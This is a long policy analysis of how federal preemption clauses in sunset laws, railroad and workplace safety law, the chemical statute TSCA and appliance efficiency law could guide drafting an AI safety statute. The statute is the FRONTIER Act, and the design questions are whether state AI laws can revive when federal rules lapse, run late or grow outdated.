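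*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) is the main theoretical account of laws that end on a set date. A temporary law lets Congress act on what it knows now and decide again once it has seen the results. That makes it attractive for new risks, about which early information is poor. Adler and Walker (2020) go further and want Congress to put expiry dates on agencies' powers, to give itself a reason to revisit old statutes.

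Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that sunsets don't usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her case persuasive for tax law but think she applies it too broadly. The two preemption statutes fit that reply fairly well, since renewals of the internet tax ban had less substance than renewal of the credit reporting provisions.

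Counting expired laws is of limited use because some expiry dates have no consequences. Congress sets end dates for many spending programs but keeps funding them after those dates pass. The Congressional Budget Office found that lawmakers had provided more than $500 billion for 2024 under authorizations that had already expired. When preemption lapses, however, states can legislate the next day, so it is better compared with laws under which someone loses a power or a protection on the expiry date.

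**Surveillance.** In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress put a four-year limit on sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One that kept an end date was section 215, which let investigators demand business records. Congress had extended it several times before Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. At the next deadline, in June 2015, Congress let the power lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a decision that year, but the public knew about the collection only because of the leak. The power lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

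A 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years, which should have been ample time for a review. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, as the government shut down. The spending law that ended the shutdown in November revived it unchanged, but only until the end of January 2026.

**Chemical plants.** A federal program required high-risk chemical facilities to have security plans against terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without debate, and the Senate left for its summer recess. The program expired, though hardly anyone in Congress had decided that the country no longer needed it.

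Evidence from the states supports the same conclusion. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt (2025) studied state laws that put end dates on agencies or regulations. They found that end dates on agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, and concluded that sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. They measured economic performance, not whether safety rules stayed up to date, but the internet tax ban's renewals in 2014 and 2015 were not active choices.

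So a sunset reliably forces action but is much less reliable at prompting careful review. Among these cases, the best reviews came when a lapse would have hurt a group with influence in Congress and lawmakers had a specific complaint about how the law was working. The complaint was identity theft in 2003 and bulk collection in 2015.

### Leverage that works once

When a bar on state law is about to expire, the companies that benefit from it need a renewal bill, and legislators who control the schedule can demand concessions in return. How much they can demand depends on how badly a lapse would hurt the companies and whether the companies believe it will happen. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) makes the related point that sophisticated actors' expectations matter as much as whether a law is renewed. A bank that expected an automatic extension in 2003 would have had no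 reason to accept free credit reports for consumers.

Companies value permanent preemption more than a few more years of it, so they will concede more to get it. The legislators negotiating with them also have reason to grant it, because they get credit for new protections now, while a future deadline would benefit their successors. Once preemption is permanent, the companies need nothing more from Congress, and Congress loses its leverage.

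People who want to remove the deadline have the advantage over time, because they need to win only once, while its supporters must defend it at every renewal. Industry won at the first renewal for cigarettes and credit reporting, and at the ninth vote for internet taxes.

### What a three-year AI clause would change

Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the federal duties on developers would expire along with the bar on state law. Safety advocates would therefore have more to lose from a lapse than consumer groups did in 2003, when every federal protection would have stayed in place if talks had failed.

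The California, New York and Illinois laws would offset part of that danger. They could presumably take effect again at once, so developers would face three sets of rules, with more likely to follow. Under the credit reporting clause, states would have had to pass new laws first. Developers would therefore have a stronger incentive to negotiate than lenders had, provided the three states keep their laws on the books and their regulators ready to enforce them.

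Congress could restore the position advocates had in 2003 by letting only the bar on state laws expire and keeping the federal duties in force. Developers would object that the other side would then have no reason to renew the bar. Consumer groups had little reason to renew in 2003, but lenders still got their bill because enough legislators valued uniform rules for their own sake.

Three years is also a short time to gather evidence. Congress had seven years of experience with the credit reporting bar and still lacked good evidence about it. Under the June draft, Congress would have only about two years of safety frameworks and audits to study. The internet tax ban also started with a three-year term, and its first renewal added two years and changed nothing else. A short first term followed by a longer second one might work better. A study due before each deadline could compare what developers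 did under the federal rules with what the blocked state laws would have required.

The deadline's time of year would also matter. A bill signed in December 2026 would put the deadline in December 2029. Congress is often rushing to pass spending laws in December, and it could easily add an extension of the AI clause to one of them. No statute can stop a later Congress from doing that. The House and Senate could adopt rules requiring a separate vote on any extension, but either chamber could waive its own rule. A spring deadline would at least avoid the worst of the rush.

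The FRONTIER Act's preemption would have no end date from the start, whereas credit reporting preemption had one until 2003. The Act's critics would have their leverage before enactment, while the sponsors still need votes, so they would have to secure an expiry date or broader powers to update the standard then.

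## Railroad safety: states may act until a federal rule covers the subject

The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 lets states regulate a subject until a federal regulator does, rather than setting an expiry date. A similar clause would close the gap that AVERI wanted fixed at the start of the FRONTIER Act.

Railroads have operated under this arrangement for more than fifty years. It has worked much better where there was no federal rule than where the federal rule was weak or old.

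### The clause, step by step

Justia's *Preemption* reproduces the preemption clause, section 20106 of title 49 of the U.S. Code. The clause's stated goal is for railroad safety rules to be "nationally uniform to the extent practicable".

A state may pass and enforce its own rule on a subject until the Secretary of Transportation "prescribes a regulation or issues an order covering the subject matter" of the state requirement. After that, a state may have a stricter rule only if the rule is necessary to reduce an "essentially local" hazard, is compatible with federal law, and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

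Suppose Montana requires railroads to inspect their tunnels every month, and no federal rule mentions tunnels. Montana can enforce its law. If the Secretary then requires an inspection once a year, Montana can no longer enforce the monthly requirement unless it can show that a particular tunnel has some unusual danger.

Courts read the exception for local hazards narrowly, and a danger that a national rule could address usually doesn't qualify. The exception would be nearly useless in an AI law, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous in every state.

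The clause sets no standard for the federal rule's quality or age, so a rule from 1975 displaces state law as completely as one issued last month.

### What it takes to cover a subject

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the clause in *CSX Transp., Inc. v. Easterwood* (1993), after a train killed a driver at a crossing in Georgia. His widow claimed that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices. The Court held that a federal rule must "substantially subsume" the subject of the state law to cover it, rather than merely touch on it. The Court called this test relatively stringent.

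Federal rules set a maximum speed for each class of track, and the train had stayed below it, so the speed claim failed. The claim about warning devices survived because federal standards for them applied only where federal money had helped pay for the devices, and none had at that crossing.

The decision looked like a modest compromise, but *The Great Train Robbery That Wasn't*, a law review comment on the case, warned that it might eventually preempt nearly all claims about crossing warnings. The next major case brought the law much closer to that result.

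In October 1993 a train killed Eddie Shanklin at a crossing in Gibson County, Tennessee. The crossing had basic warning signs but no gates or flashing lights. The state had bought the signs with federal money under a program meant to put at least a sign at every crossing. A jury found the railroad negligent and awarded his widow damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that result in *Norfolk Southern R. Co. v. Shanklin* in 2000.

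The Court reasoned that the federal regulations set a standard of adequacy for every device bought with federal funds. Once Tennessee used the funds, that standard replaced the state's, and a jury could no longer decide whether the signs were good enough. This was true even if the state should have chosen better devices at the start, or if conditions had since changed so that the crossing needed gates. Tennessee could still install gates itself, but its courts could not hold the railroad liable for the old signs.

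The Justice Department had argued against this outcome, telling the Court that minimum signs installed with federal money should not displace state law. The Court rejected that reading because it contradicted the regulations' wording and the position the government had taken in *Easterwood*.

Ginsburg (2000), dissenting in *Norfolk Southern Railway Company v. Dedra Shanklin*, objected that the ruling displaced state negligence law without putting a real federal standard of conduct in its place. Breyer (2000), concurring in the same case, agreed with her that, as a matter of policy, minimum federal standards should not block state negligence suits. But he thought the government had the legal power to block them and had used it, and that the agency could amend its regulations if it wanted a different result.

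A federal rule can cover a subject without making anyone safer, and an AI clause with the same wording would carry the same risk. If the Under Secretary of Commerce required developers to "assess cyber capabilities" without further detail, a developer could argue that this requirement covered the subject and displaced a state law listing the tests to run. The state would reply that one vague sentence doesn't substantially subsume a detailed law. *Easterwood* supports the state, but *Shanklin* gives the developer a respectable argument.

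### The Minot derailment and the 2007 amendment

On January 18, 2002, a Canadian Pacific train derailed near Minot, North Dakota, and released a cloud of anhydrous ammonia into a residential area. One person died. The Minnesota Court of Appeals counted 322 injured in a later case, while the Center for Progressive Reform puts the number at almost 1,500. Federal investigators traced the derailment to fractures in temporary joints that the railroad had used to repair the track.

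Some victims settled early, and a Minneapolis jury awarded four others nearly $1.86 million, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. But hundreds of cases were still pending, and the railroad argued that federal track rules covered the subject of track inspection. The Eighth Circuit agreed in *Tom Lundeen v. Canadian Pacific Railway Company* in 2006. Rosenbaum (2007) dismissed that case and thirty related ones in February 2007, in *Tom Lundeen et al. v. Canadian Pacific Railway Company et al.*

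These plaintiffs were in a worse position than Shanklin's widow. She had argued that the federal minimum was too low, while they alleged that the railroad had failed to inspect and repair its track properly. The federal inspection rules blocked their suits even if the railroad had broken those rules. Federal regulators could still fine the railroad, but the fine would not compensate anyone whose lungs were damaged.

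Congress amended the clause in August 2007, five and a half years after the derailment. The amendment allows a suit for damages under state law if a company broke a federal safety rule, failed to follow a plan or standard it had adopted under a federal rule, or broke a state law that the clause permits. Congress applied the change to events going back to January 18, 2002, the day of the derailment. In 2008 the Eighth Circuit upheld the amendment over one judge's dissent, withdrew its earlier ruling and sent the cases back to state court. The railroad asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Kagan, Hertz and colleagues argued against review in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

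The amendment restored a remedy against companies that break federal rules, but it left people unprotected where the rule itself is poor. In the Eighth Circuit's *Grade v. BNSF Railway Co* (2012), for example, a driver who had hit a railcar stopped at a crossing sued over the warnings. The court held that the regulations on federally funded devices didn't set a standard of care for the railroad, so the railroad had no federal duty to violate. *Shanklin* still controlled, twelve years after Breyer had pointed out that the agency could change the regulations.

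The most useful part of the amendment for AI is the provision on a company's own plans. A similar provision in the FRONTIER Act would let an injured person sue a developer that ignored its own safety framework. Companies might respond by promising less in their frameworks, so the provision would work well only if federal requirements for frameworks were strict.

### Train crews and the decision not to regulate

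Railroads cut the average crew from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, and some now run trains with one. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which exercises the Secretary's safety powers, had no rule on minimum crew size. States could therefore set their own minimums, and in 2015 California required two people on freight trains.

The FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew size in August 2013, a month after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Quebec and killed 47 people. The committee's working group couldn't agree on recommendations. In 2016 the agency proposed requiring two people on most trains, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. In the withdrawal, the agency also claimed to "negatively preempt any state laws" requiring a minimum crew, as the Eleventh Circuit recounts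 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

Under the theory of negative preemption, an agency may study a subject and conclude that nobody should regulate it, and that conclusion displaces state law just as a rule would. Here it would have left crew size with no federal or state minimum, even though the clause was designed to let states fill federal gaps.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the withdrawal aside. The court treated the withdrawal as a national rule permitting one-person crews. The FRA had proposed nearly the opposite and had never asked for comments on such a rule. The court also found that the agency had neither answered the safety concerns most commenters raised nor justified preempting state laws.

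FreightWaves reported in *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* that the Association of American Railroads, the trade group for the major freight railroads, called the decision perplexing and pointed out that the FRA had never regulated crew size. States had been free to regulate it because there was no federal rule.

One judge on the panel would not have decided whether the withdrawal preempted state law. The majority objected to the agency's procedure and reasoning, so an agency might succeed if it announced in advance that it was considering a national policy of no minimum, answered the safety evidence and explained why states should not act. An AI regulator hostile to state laws could try the same under a clause copied from the railroad statute.

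### The 2024 crew rule and what the court decided

The FRA tried again in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favor of a rule. The final rule took effect in June 2024. It requires two crew members by default but allows one-person crews in some cases. Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety practices. The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the agency's approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two.

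The FRA expects the rule to preempt state laws on crew size. A state that wants two people on every freight train would then have to accept any exceptions the FRA grants. Sixteen states nonetheless filed a brief defending the rule when railroads challenged it.

The rule survived a change of administration. The union SMART-TD (2025) reported that a Justice Department lawyer defended it in court in June 2025, after President Trump returned to office. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1. FreightWaves's *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reported that Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented because she thought the FRA had neither explained its change of position nor properly considered the cost. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* similarly argues that no substantial data show a need for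 a second person.

The majority accepted that the FRA lacked such data and held that it didn't need them. The agency had relied on the growth of trains to nearly three miles long, a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, and crews' accounts of near misses. Major rail accidents are rare, and the court refused to make the FRA wait for enough of them to produce firm statistics. The ruling is encouraging for an AI agency, which would also have to act on limited evidence about rare disasters. The FDA fared worse in court with its first picture warnings for cigarettes, partly because it had claimed they would have a measurable effect on smoking.

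The ruling would also make it harder to force an agency to update an old rule. The Secretary must issue safety rules "as necessary", and the court read those words as giving the agency discretion over when to regulate and on what subjects. It cited a decision about similar wording in environmental law, in which judges held that they could not review an agency's choice not to act. Courts would probably read the FRONTIER Act's "necessary or appropriate" the same way, so a state or advocacy group could rarely use that phrase to force an update.

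The court also rejected the railroads' complaint that the FRA had missed a twelve-month statutory deadline for finishing a rule. If Congress doesn't attach a consequence to a deadline, courts ordinarily won't impose one. Someone who wants faster action can ask a judge to order the agency to act.

Congress may put the crew requirement into a statute. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add rail safety provisions to a transportation bill, including a two-person crew mandate that Trump supported, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). Progressive Railroading reported that the committee then approved the whole bill and that the railroads objected, saying its mandates would raise costs without proven safety benefits. A statute would prevent a later FRA from undoing the requirement, but it would also be harder to revise if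 automation eventually made one-person trains safer.

Without a statute, a future FRA could approve one-person crews freely, and states would be unable to block them. If it repealed the rule, states could set their own minimums again, unless the agency successfully revived negative preemption. Under this clause, states can therefore have more power when there is no federal rule than when there is a weak one.

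### The same gap in workplace safety law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 uses a similar design. States may regulate a workplace hazard if no federal standard on it is in effect. Once one is, a state that wants to regulate the hazard needs a federally approved plan with standards at least as effective as the federal ones. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not impose its own training and licensing rules on hazardous-waste workers, even though the rules were meant to protect the public as well as workers, because federal training standards existed and Illinois had no approved plan for the subject.

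The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted most of its limits on workers' exposure to chemicals in 1971, largely from lists drawn up in the 1960s. Many are still in force, and OSHA acknowledges that many are outdated. In 1989 it tried to tighten 212 limits and add 164 new ones in a single rule. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that workers faced a significant risk. That requirement came from a 1980 Supreme Court case on benzene. In the crew-size case, the Eleventh Circuit held that the railroad statute doesn't require a similar finding.

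An outdated federal limit still counts as a standard in effect, so states without an approved plan cannot set their own. A state with an approved plan can set stricter limits, as California has for many chemicals. That is an advantage over the railroad clause, which allows stricter state rules only for local hazards. But a plan is expensive because the state must run its own inspection and enforcement program, and many states have chosen not to.

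### Drafting a clause that notices age

Congress could keep the railroad design's main benefit and add a limit on how long a rule counts as covering a subject. One version would let states regulate a subject unless, within the past two years, the Under Secretary had issued a rule on it or found, after public comment, that the existing rule still gave adequate protection. If the two years ran out, the federal rule would remain as a minimum and states could set stricter requirements. The statute would set this consequence, so nobody would need to persuade a court to create one. The next federal rule or finding would again bar states from regulating the subject.

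To keep an agency from renewing a poor rule with only general assurances, the clause could require the finding to address recent incidents, current model capabilities and any stricter state proposals, and let states challenge the finding in court. Judges would still defer to the agency on technical questions, so these provisions would catch neglect more reliably than bad judgment.

Congress should also define "covering". A federal rule should displace a state duty only if it itself requires developers to address the same risk with the same kind of precaution. A federal rule on reporting cyber incidents would then not displace a state rule on testing for cyber capabilities. Guidance and federal grant conditions wouldn't count, which would avoid the result in *Shanklin*.

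One more sentence in the statute would prevent negative preemption: "A decision not to issue a rule, or to withdraw or repeal one, does not displace state law." Congress could still vote explicitly to leave an AI risk unregulated nationwide.

Developers would object that a two-year limit revives the uncertainty that preemption was meant to end. They could reduce that uncertainty by pressing the agency to finish its reviews on time, so they would have an interest in keeping the federal rule current. State legislatures might also be too slow to act during a short lapse in federal coverage. That would make the limit easier for industry to accept, but it would weaken the threat of state regulation unless states could have laws in place beforehand and enforce them as soon as federal coverage ended.

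## Chemical regulation: a bar on state law that ends if the agency is late

Since 2016, federal law has barred states from adopting new restrictions on certain chemicals while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evaluates them. If the EPA misses its deadline, states may act again. This is the closest American precedent for preemption that lapses because a federal agency is late. The bar has lapsed for twenty chemicals so far, but states seem to have made almost no use of the chance to act.

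### Why the 1976 act left so much to the states

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk", but only by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned nearly all asbestos products. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Although the judges didn't doubt that asbestos was dangerous, they objected that EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly weighed the options in between, such as warning labels.

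EPA couldn't ban asbestos, so it had little chance of banning chemicals that scientists had studied less. It completed no other ban under that section before Congress rewrote the act, and in four decades it restricted only five chemicals or chemical groups out of tens of thousands.

States could act in the meantime because the original preemption clause, in force until 2016, limited their authority only if EPA had issued a rule or required testing. California has required warnings about carcinogens since the 1980s under Proposition 65, a ballot measure. Washington and Maine restricted the flame retardant decaBDE in 2007. Vogel describes how manufacturers facing such laws came to support a stronger federal one. In 2015 the House passed its version of the reform 398 to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service. The final act of June 2016 dropped the "least burdensome" test and gave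 EPA deadlines for evaluating chemicals already on the market.

### Which federal decisions displace state law

Under section 18 of the reformed act, as currently codified, two kinds of final EPA decision stop states from restricting a chemical. One is a rule restricting the chemical, which preempts state law from the day it takes effect, much as in the railroad statute. The other is a finding that the chemical presents no unreasonable risk. Congress thus gave EPA the power of negative preemption that the railroad agency tried to claim, but EPA must complete a full evaluation before using it.

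Either decision preempts state law only for the hazards and uses that EPA considered. If EPA evaluates a solvent only as a metal degreaser, a state can still ban craft glue that contains it.

Two cutoff dates protect older state laws. States may keep enforcing restrictions on specific chemicals that they imposed before April 22, 2016. They may also take any action under a state law in effect on August 31, 2003, and EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* reads this as covering regulations a state has not yet written. California can therefore keep adding chemicals to its Proposition 65 list.

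States may also make companies report information that the federal government doesn't require, and injured people may still sue for damages. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would bar state disclosure rules.

### The pause, followed through one chemical

The pause begins when EPA publishes the scope of an evaluation, a document listing the uses and hazards EPA will study. During the pause, states may not adopt new restrictions on those uses, but they may enforce existing ones. The pause ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when the statutory deadline passes, "whichever is earlier". The deadline is three years after the evaluation begins, and EPA may extend it by six months. The pause applies only to chemicals EPA has designated as high priority. The first ten chemicals EPA evaluated under the reform were exempt.

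EPA designated the next twenty in December 2019. One was 1,2-dichloropropane, a solvent that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified as a human carcinogen in 2014, after a cluster of bile duct cancers among Japanese print workers.

| Date | What happened to 1,2-dichloropropane | New state restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | EPA began the evaluation | Allowed |
| August 2020 | EPA published the scope, two months late | Paused |
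| June 2023 | The extended statutory deadline passed | Allowed again |
| November 2024 | A court approved a new deadline | Allowed |
| September 2026 | EPA released a draft evaluation | Allowed |
| December 31, 2026 | Final evaluation due under the court order | Barred for uses EPA finds safe, otherwise allowed |
| December 2028 | Federal rule due if EPA finds a risk (extendable) | Barred for the uses covered, once the rule takes effect |

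EPA released the draft on September 2, according to Bergeson (2026), in *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*. By then states had been free to act for more than three years, longer than the pause had lasted. If EPA finds a risk, states will probably stay free to act for several more years, because EPA also issues its rules late. It finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, and a final rule was due two years later. EPA had not issued one by June 2026, according to Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026), in *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

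### Waivers that EPA grants by staying silent

A state that doesn't want to wait for the pause to end can ask EPA for a waiver. EPA must grant it if the state's concern is based on peer-reviewed science and the restriction would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor cause a violation of federal law. EPA must also grant a waiver if the state enacted its law, or at least proposed its rule, early enough, usually before EPA published the scope.

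The EPA Administrator must personally decide on the request within 110 days. If the Administrator doesn't answer, it is approved automatically ten days later, and nobody can challenge that approval in court. The waiver lasts until EPA publishes its evaluation.

Waivers from a final federal decision are much harder to get. The state must show "compelling conditions", EPA has discretion to refuse, and nothing happens if EPA misses its 180-day deadline to answer. The act therefore protects states best against a slow evaluation and gives them little protection against a poor or outdated rule.

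### Twenty-nine missed deadlines out of thirty

*EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that EPA missed the deadline for nine of the first ten evaluations by two to seven months. The tenth was four days late, but the auditors counted it as on time. EPA then missed the June 2023 deadline for all twenty chemicals in the next group. It finished the first of them, the flame retardant TCEP, in September 2024, fifteen months late.

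EPA agreed in a court settlement to complete all twenty reviews by the end of 2026, more than three years after the statutory deadline (Borst 2024, *EPA agrees to new deadlines for overdue chemical reviews*). By June 2026 it had finished ten. A judge has also moved one of the court deadlines from December 2025 to April 2026, according to E&E News' *EPA rushes to finish 6 chemical reviews by year’s end* (2025).

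EPA told the auditors that it lacked staff, but in April 2026 it proposed cutting about 61 positions from its chemicals work. Its authority to charge manufacturers fees was due to expire that September.

The threat of a lapse hasn't made EPA punctual, perhaps because EPA loses nothing when the pause ends. Manufacturers lose their protection from new state laws, so the clause could speed EPA up only if they pressed it to finish. There is little evidence that they have. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, did sue over two late evaluations (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024, *District Court Approves Consent Decrees Establishing Deadlines for Completing TSCA Risk Evaluations*), but manufacturers had requested both, and the pause doesn't apply to requested evaluations. In February 2026 the Chlor-Vinyl Industry Alliance (2026) asked EPA to seek changes to the court deadlines, which it considered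 unrealistic. The alliance probably wouldn't have wanted the evaluations to take longer if its members feared state bans.

### Why the states left the window unused

No state appears to have relied on the lapse to restrict any of the twenty chemicals, or to have requested a waiver during the pause. A waiver request would have been hard to miss because the statute requires public notice, but a state law that relied on the lapse might have drawn less attention. California did ban DEHP, one of the twenty, from intravenous bags in 2024, but the federal act doesn't cover medical devices, so California could have passed that law during the pause too.

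One deterrent is that a law passed after a lapse may not last. Once EPA issues its own rule, a state can no longer enforce its restriction on the same uses, because the protection for older laws covers only those dating from April 2016 or earlier. A state restriction on 1,2-dichloropropane passed in 2024 could become unenforceable around 2029.

The law is also uncertain. EPA says it doesn't settle disputes over whether federal law preempts a particular state law, so a state might find out only when a company sues. The company could argue that the court's new deadline extended the pause. The text refers only to the statutory deadline, which suggests the pause was not extended, but a cautious attorney general would notice the risk.

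State capacity also matters. Evaluating an industrial solvent takes toxicologists and exposure data, and if EPA couldn't finish in three and a half years, few states could do it in one legislative session. States do regulate particular chemicals when they have a reason to. New York limited 1,4-dioxane in household cleaning products and Minnesota restricted trichloroethylene, both while EPA was still evaluating them. The pause never applied to either chemical because both were in the first group of ten. State officials also look for exemptions. Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question* (2025) lists four flame retardants that are exempt from the pause because EPA started reviewing them before the reform.

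The fact that states didn't use the window is weak evidence against lapse clauses in general, because many states may not have wanted to regulate these twenty chemicals. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, already have AI laws that a lapse would let them enforce.

### What industry and the states want changed

Business groups mostly blame EPA for the reform's troubles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) praise the intent of the 2016 law but point to problems in carrying it out, particularly at EPA. Companies also worry about state regulation. *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, a law firm's comparison of draft bills, refers to an "expanding universe" of state chemical rules.

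Some states would rather have a strong federal rule than the freedom to write their own. In January 2025 the New York Attorney General (2025) led a brief defending EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, even though they would displace new state ones. The Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's restrictions on September 15, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Under section 18, only a federal rule or a finding of no unreasonable risk displaces state restrictions, so states can presumably regulate methylene chloride again. By contrast, if a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's framework requirements, section 9 would still bar states from replacing them.

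Republicans on a House committee circulated a draft revision of the act in January 2026. EWG, an environmental group that opposes the draft, says in *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) that it would make state laws easier for industry to challenge. A Senate draft in February focused on new chemicals and would extend EPA's power to collect fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). Sponsors had introduced neither draft by the end of June. A separate bill from Senator Pete Ricketts would add to EPA's work on each evaluation, which would probably lead to more missed deadlines unless the agency got more staff.

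Democrats showed little enthusiasm for either draft, and they won control of Congress in November (Aidala 2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). Any revision that weakens state authority now looks less likely to pass.

### A version for AI

If the FRONTIER Act followed the chemical model, states could still regulate a subject, such as outside audits, until the Under Secretary proposed a federal rule on it. States could then impose no new requirements on that subject for up to one year, rather than three, which is far too long for AI. A final rule issued within the year would preempt state law on the subject. If the Under Secretary missed that deadline, states could impose new requirements again.

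If the agency never started work, no state law would be blocked. EPA designated five more chemicals as high priority in December 2024, including vinyl chloride, but by June 2026 it had not published a final scope for any of them, so the pause on state law had not begun for these chemicals.

If Congress adapts the chemical pause for AI, it should change two details. The chemical pause stops states from adopting restrictions, so a legislature can't have one ready when the pause ends. An AI clause could block only enforcement, which would let states pass laws in advance that take effect if preemption lapses. It could also let a law that took effect during a lapse stay in force for, say, three years after the federal rule is issued, to give legislators a reason to write such laws.

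These changes deal with a late agency, but an outdated rule is a harder problem. A judge can tell whether an agency missed a deadline by comparing two dates. Deciding whether a rule on AI testing is outdated would require the judge to choose between experts, and the judge would probably defer to the agency. Section 18 includes no test for whether a rule is outdated, so an old rule displaces state law as fully as a new one, as it does under the railroad clause.

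A statute could make staleness provable by tying it to a measurable fact. For example, a rule could stop preempting state law once the largest reported training run uses ten times as much computation as the largest on the day the rule was issued. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, that would take about 17 months. Any court could apply this test, but it would measure how much the industry had changed, which is only loosely related to whether the rule still worked. A trigger based on what models can do would be more relevant, but easier to dispute.

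A better approach is to extend the chemical act's automatic waiver to federal rules already in force, so that the agency has a deadline to respond when a state claims a rule is out of date. The state would identify a specific gap, such as the lack of a required test for whether a model can evade monitoring, and submit published evidence and the text of its own requirement. The Under Secretary would have 110 days to approve the request, fix the federal rule, or refuse with reasons. If the Under Secretary did none of these in time, the request would be approved automatically.

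After a refusal, a judge would decide the narrower question of whether substantial evidence supports the Under Secretary's claim that the existing rule deals with this gap. The Ninth Circuit decided a similar question in May 2026, when it sent back EPA's rule on decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving wastewater and several other sources of exposure unregulated. That part of the act requires EPA to restrict such chemicals, so an AI statute would need a similar duty to address known catastrophic risks.

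Congress should apply that standard only to refusals. Bergeson (2026) notes in *The East Fork Decision* that the standard is stricter than the usual test for agency decisions. The Fifth Circuit relied on it to strike down the methylene chloride rule, and an AI agency with little data on rare disasters might never meet it when trying to strengthen a rule. Developers would object, with some reason, that applying it only to refusals is lopsided, because a requirement that California won through a waiver would in practice bind companies everywhere. Keeping the chemical act's condition that a state law must not unduly burden interstate commerce would partly address this objection.

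The methylene chloride case took more than two years, so the statute would also have to say whether the state's requirement applies while a court reviews a refusal. An Under Secretary could still issue a carefully drafted refusal to every request on day 109. A fixed age limit on federal rules, like the two-year limit suggested for the railroad clause, would apply to some of the outdated rules that those refusals left in place.

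## Appliance efficiency: review deadlines inside a preemptive law

When the EPA is late with a chemical evaluation, states may regulate the chemical again. Federal appliance law has deadlines too, but if the Department of Energy (DOE) misses one, the old efficiency standard stays in force and states still may not set a stricter one. Someone has to sue to make DOE act. DOE had missed every deadline that came due by 2007, and in 2021 it was late on about half its standards.

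### From state rules to a six-year cycle

Congress called for efficiency targets in 1975 and binding national standards in 1978. But in 1982 and 1983 DOE declined to set standards for eight of 13 product types because it thought they would save too little energy, according to *The Department of Energy's Appliance and Equipment Standards Program* (Offutt 2022). Several states were writing their own standards, and manufacturers wanted a single national set. In the *National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987*, Congress wrote standards for 11 product categories into law, told DOE when to revise them, and made it much harder for states to get permission to set stricter ones.

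Klass (2019) reports that appliances account for about 70% of the energy used in buildings, and that the bar on state standards means states can do little about them, however ambitious their building codes are. The Ninth Circuit also used this statute to strike down Berkeley's ban on fossil-fuel infrastructure.

The first deadlines required one or two revisions of each standard. In 2007 Congress added a repeating requirement that, within six years of issuing a standard, DOE either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that no change is needed. If DOE proposes a change, the final rule is due two years later, and manufacturers then get three or five years to comply. If DOE met each deadline exactly, a standard issued in January 2010 would be replaced between January 2021 and January 2023. That pace may be tolerable for refrigerators, but an AI standard would need a far shorter cycle.

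The law also requires DOE's revisions to achieve the greatest improvement in efficiency that is "technologically feasible and economically justified". A court can use that test to review a decision to leave a standard unchanged. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "necessary or appropriate" gives a court much less basis for review.

### Thirty-four deadlines, none met

By January 2007, DOE had missed all 34 rulemaking deadlines that had come due, according to *Energy Efficiency* (2007), a Government Accountability Office audit. DOE had issued 11 of the rules late and had not issued the other 23. Twelve of those 23 were at least ten years overdue.

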